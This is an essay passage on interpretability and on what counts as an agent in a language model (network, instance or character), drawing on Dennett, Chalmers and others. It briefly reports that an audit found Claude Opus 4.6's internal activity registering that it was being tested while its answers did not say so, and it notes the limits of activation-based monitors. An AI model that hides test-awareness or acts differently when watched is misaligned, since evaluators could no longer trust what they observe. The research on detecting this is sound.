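*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's newer methods, which translates a network's internal activity into ordinary sentences. The method trains two copies of a language model together. The first turns a list of internal numbers into text, and the second tries to reconstruct the numbers from that text alone. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these texts revealed cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was taking a test, although its answers did not mention this.

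This is close to Dennett's test for a pattern, but the interpreter that recovers the numbers is itself a large language model, so it may supply some of the information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't directly reward faithful explanations, and they checked their findings by other methods. Lindsey says that monitors in regular use are now built on tools of this kind, but that the tools are not reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

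Some researchers are more hopeful about the lower levels. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the famous examples of neurons with several unrelated functions came mostly from fixable faults in early networks and weak tools, and that most neurons in today's large models have one main function. A preliminary audit of one language model found that this was true of roughly 90% of its neurons. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important but thinks the excitement about it went too far. Even if Cammarata is right, a list of what each neuron does doesn't yet explain the algorithm. An engineer who could name every gate in the Life chess machine would still have to work out that the gates together carry out a search.

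### Three candidates in a language model

When the Life chess machine plays itself, one program chooses the moves for two players with opposite goals. A language model can produce far more than two. The same network can write a chess teacher's advice in one conversation and a beginner's blunders in another, so there are several things that somebody might mean by calling the model an agent:

| Candidate | What it is | Difficulty |
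|---|---|---|
| The network | One fixed set of weights | It serves many conversations at once, with conflicting goals |
| The running instance | One execution of the network on particular hardware | A conversation can continue on different hardware |
| The character | The speaker that the text presents | Characters in novels also have goals, but they do nothing |

The description on the tape of Turing's universal machine determines which machine it imitates. Similarly, the text at the start of a conversation does much to determine which character the network will produce. If a user asks for a beginner who keeps losing her queen, an observer will predict the moves better by treating the beginner as the player than by expecting the best move the network could find.

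The comparison is imperfect, because a universal machine reproduces another machine's steps exactly and adds no tendencies of its own. A network might add some, as Leela's preference for safety suggests. If some goal affected every character that a language model simulated, that would be a reason to ascribe the goal to the network.

Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes a candidate between the instance and the character. He argues that users talk to quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer, whether or not it has a mind. He identifies the quasi-agent with a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than with the abstract model or the hardware instance. This fits how people use chatbots, since a user who returns to a conversation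 the next day expects it to continue even if a different machine runs it. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, replies that Chalmers largely sidesteps the interesting question by concentrating on the mechanics of the interaction and leaving out experience.

Interpretationists would drop the "quasi". Their view, which is close to Dennett's, is that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them explains its behaviour well. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied this view to language models in 2025. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) used it in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* to tackle a puzzle about names. If a language model only passes on what people have written, as a library does, its words can get their meaning from those people. But a model can also invent a name for something new, and no one has used that name before to give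 it a meaning. One solution is that the model itself intends the name to refer to the thing. Lederman and Mahowald stress that, if interpretationism is right, even very simple creatures could have beliefs.

For the same reason, we can't choose between the three candidates using interpretationism alone. The beginner's moves fit both a beginner who wants to win and a network that is trying to portray one, and by Dennett's test both descriptions may be real patterns. Interpretationism would also attribute the same beliefs to the lookup table as to the search program, which is a further weakness. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, avoid relying on behaviour alone by asking about internal representations as well as dispositions to act.

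The critics deny that any of these levels contains a believer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats conversation with a chatbot as a kind of make-believe, which would make the chatbot's character like one in a novel. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, suggests a more manageable question: whether the model has reasons for what it writes, as a person answering a question usually does.

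Unlike a character in a finished novel, who can't answer a move the author did not foresee, the beginner in the conversation will respond to any move the user makes. Researchers could test whether her wish to win helps produce that response. They could look for activity in the network that represents the wish, change it, and see whether she starts trying to lose. If she did, and the network's other characters still played to win, the goal would belong more to her than to the network. If the others also started trying to lose, it would belong to the network.
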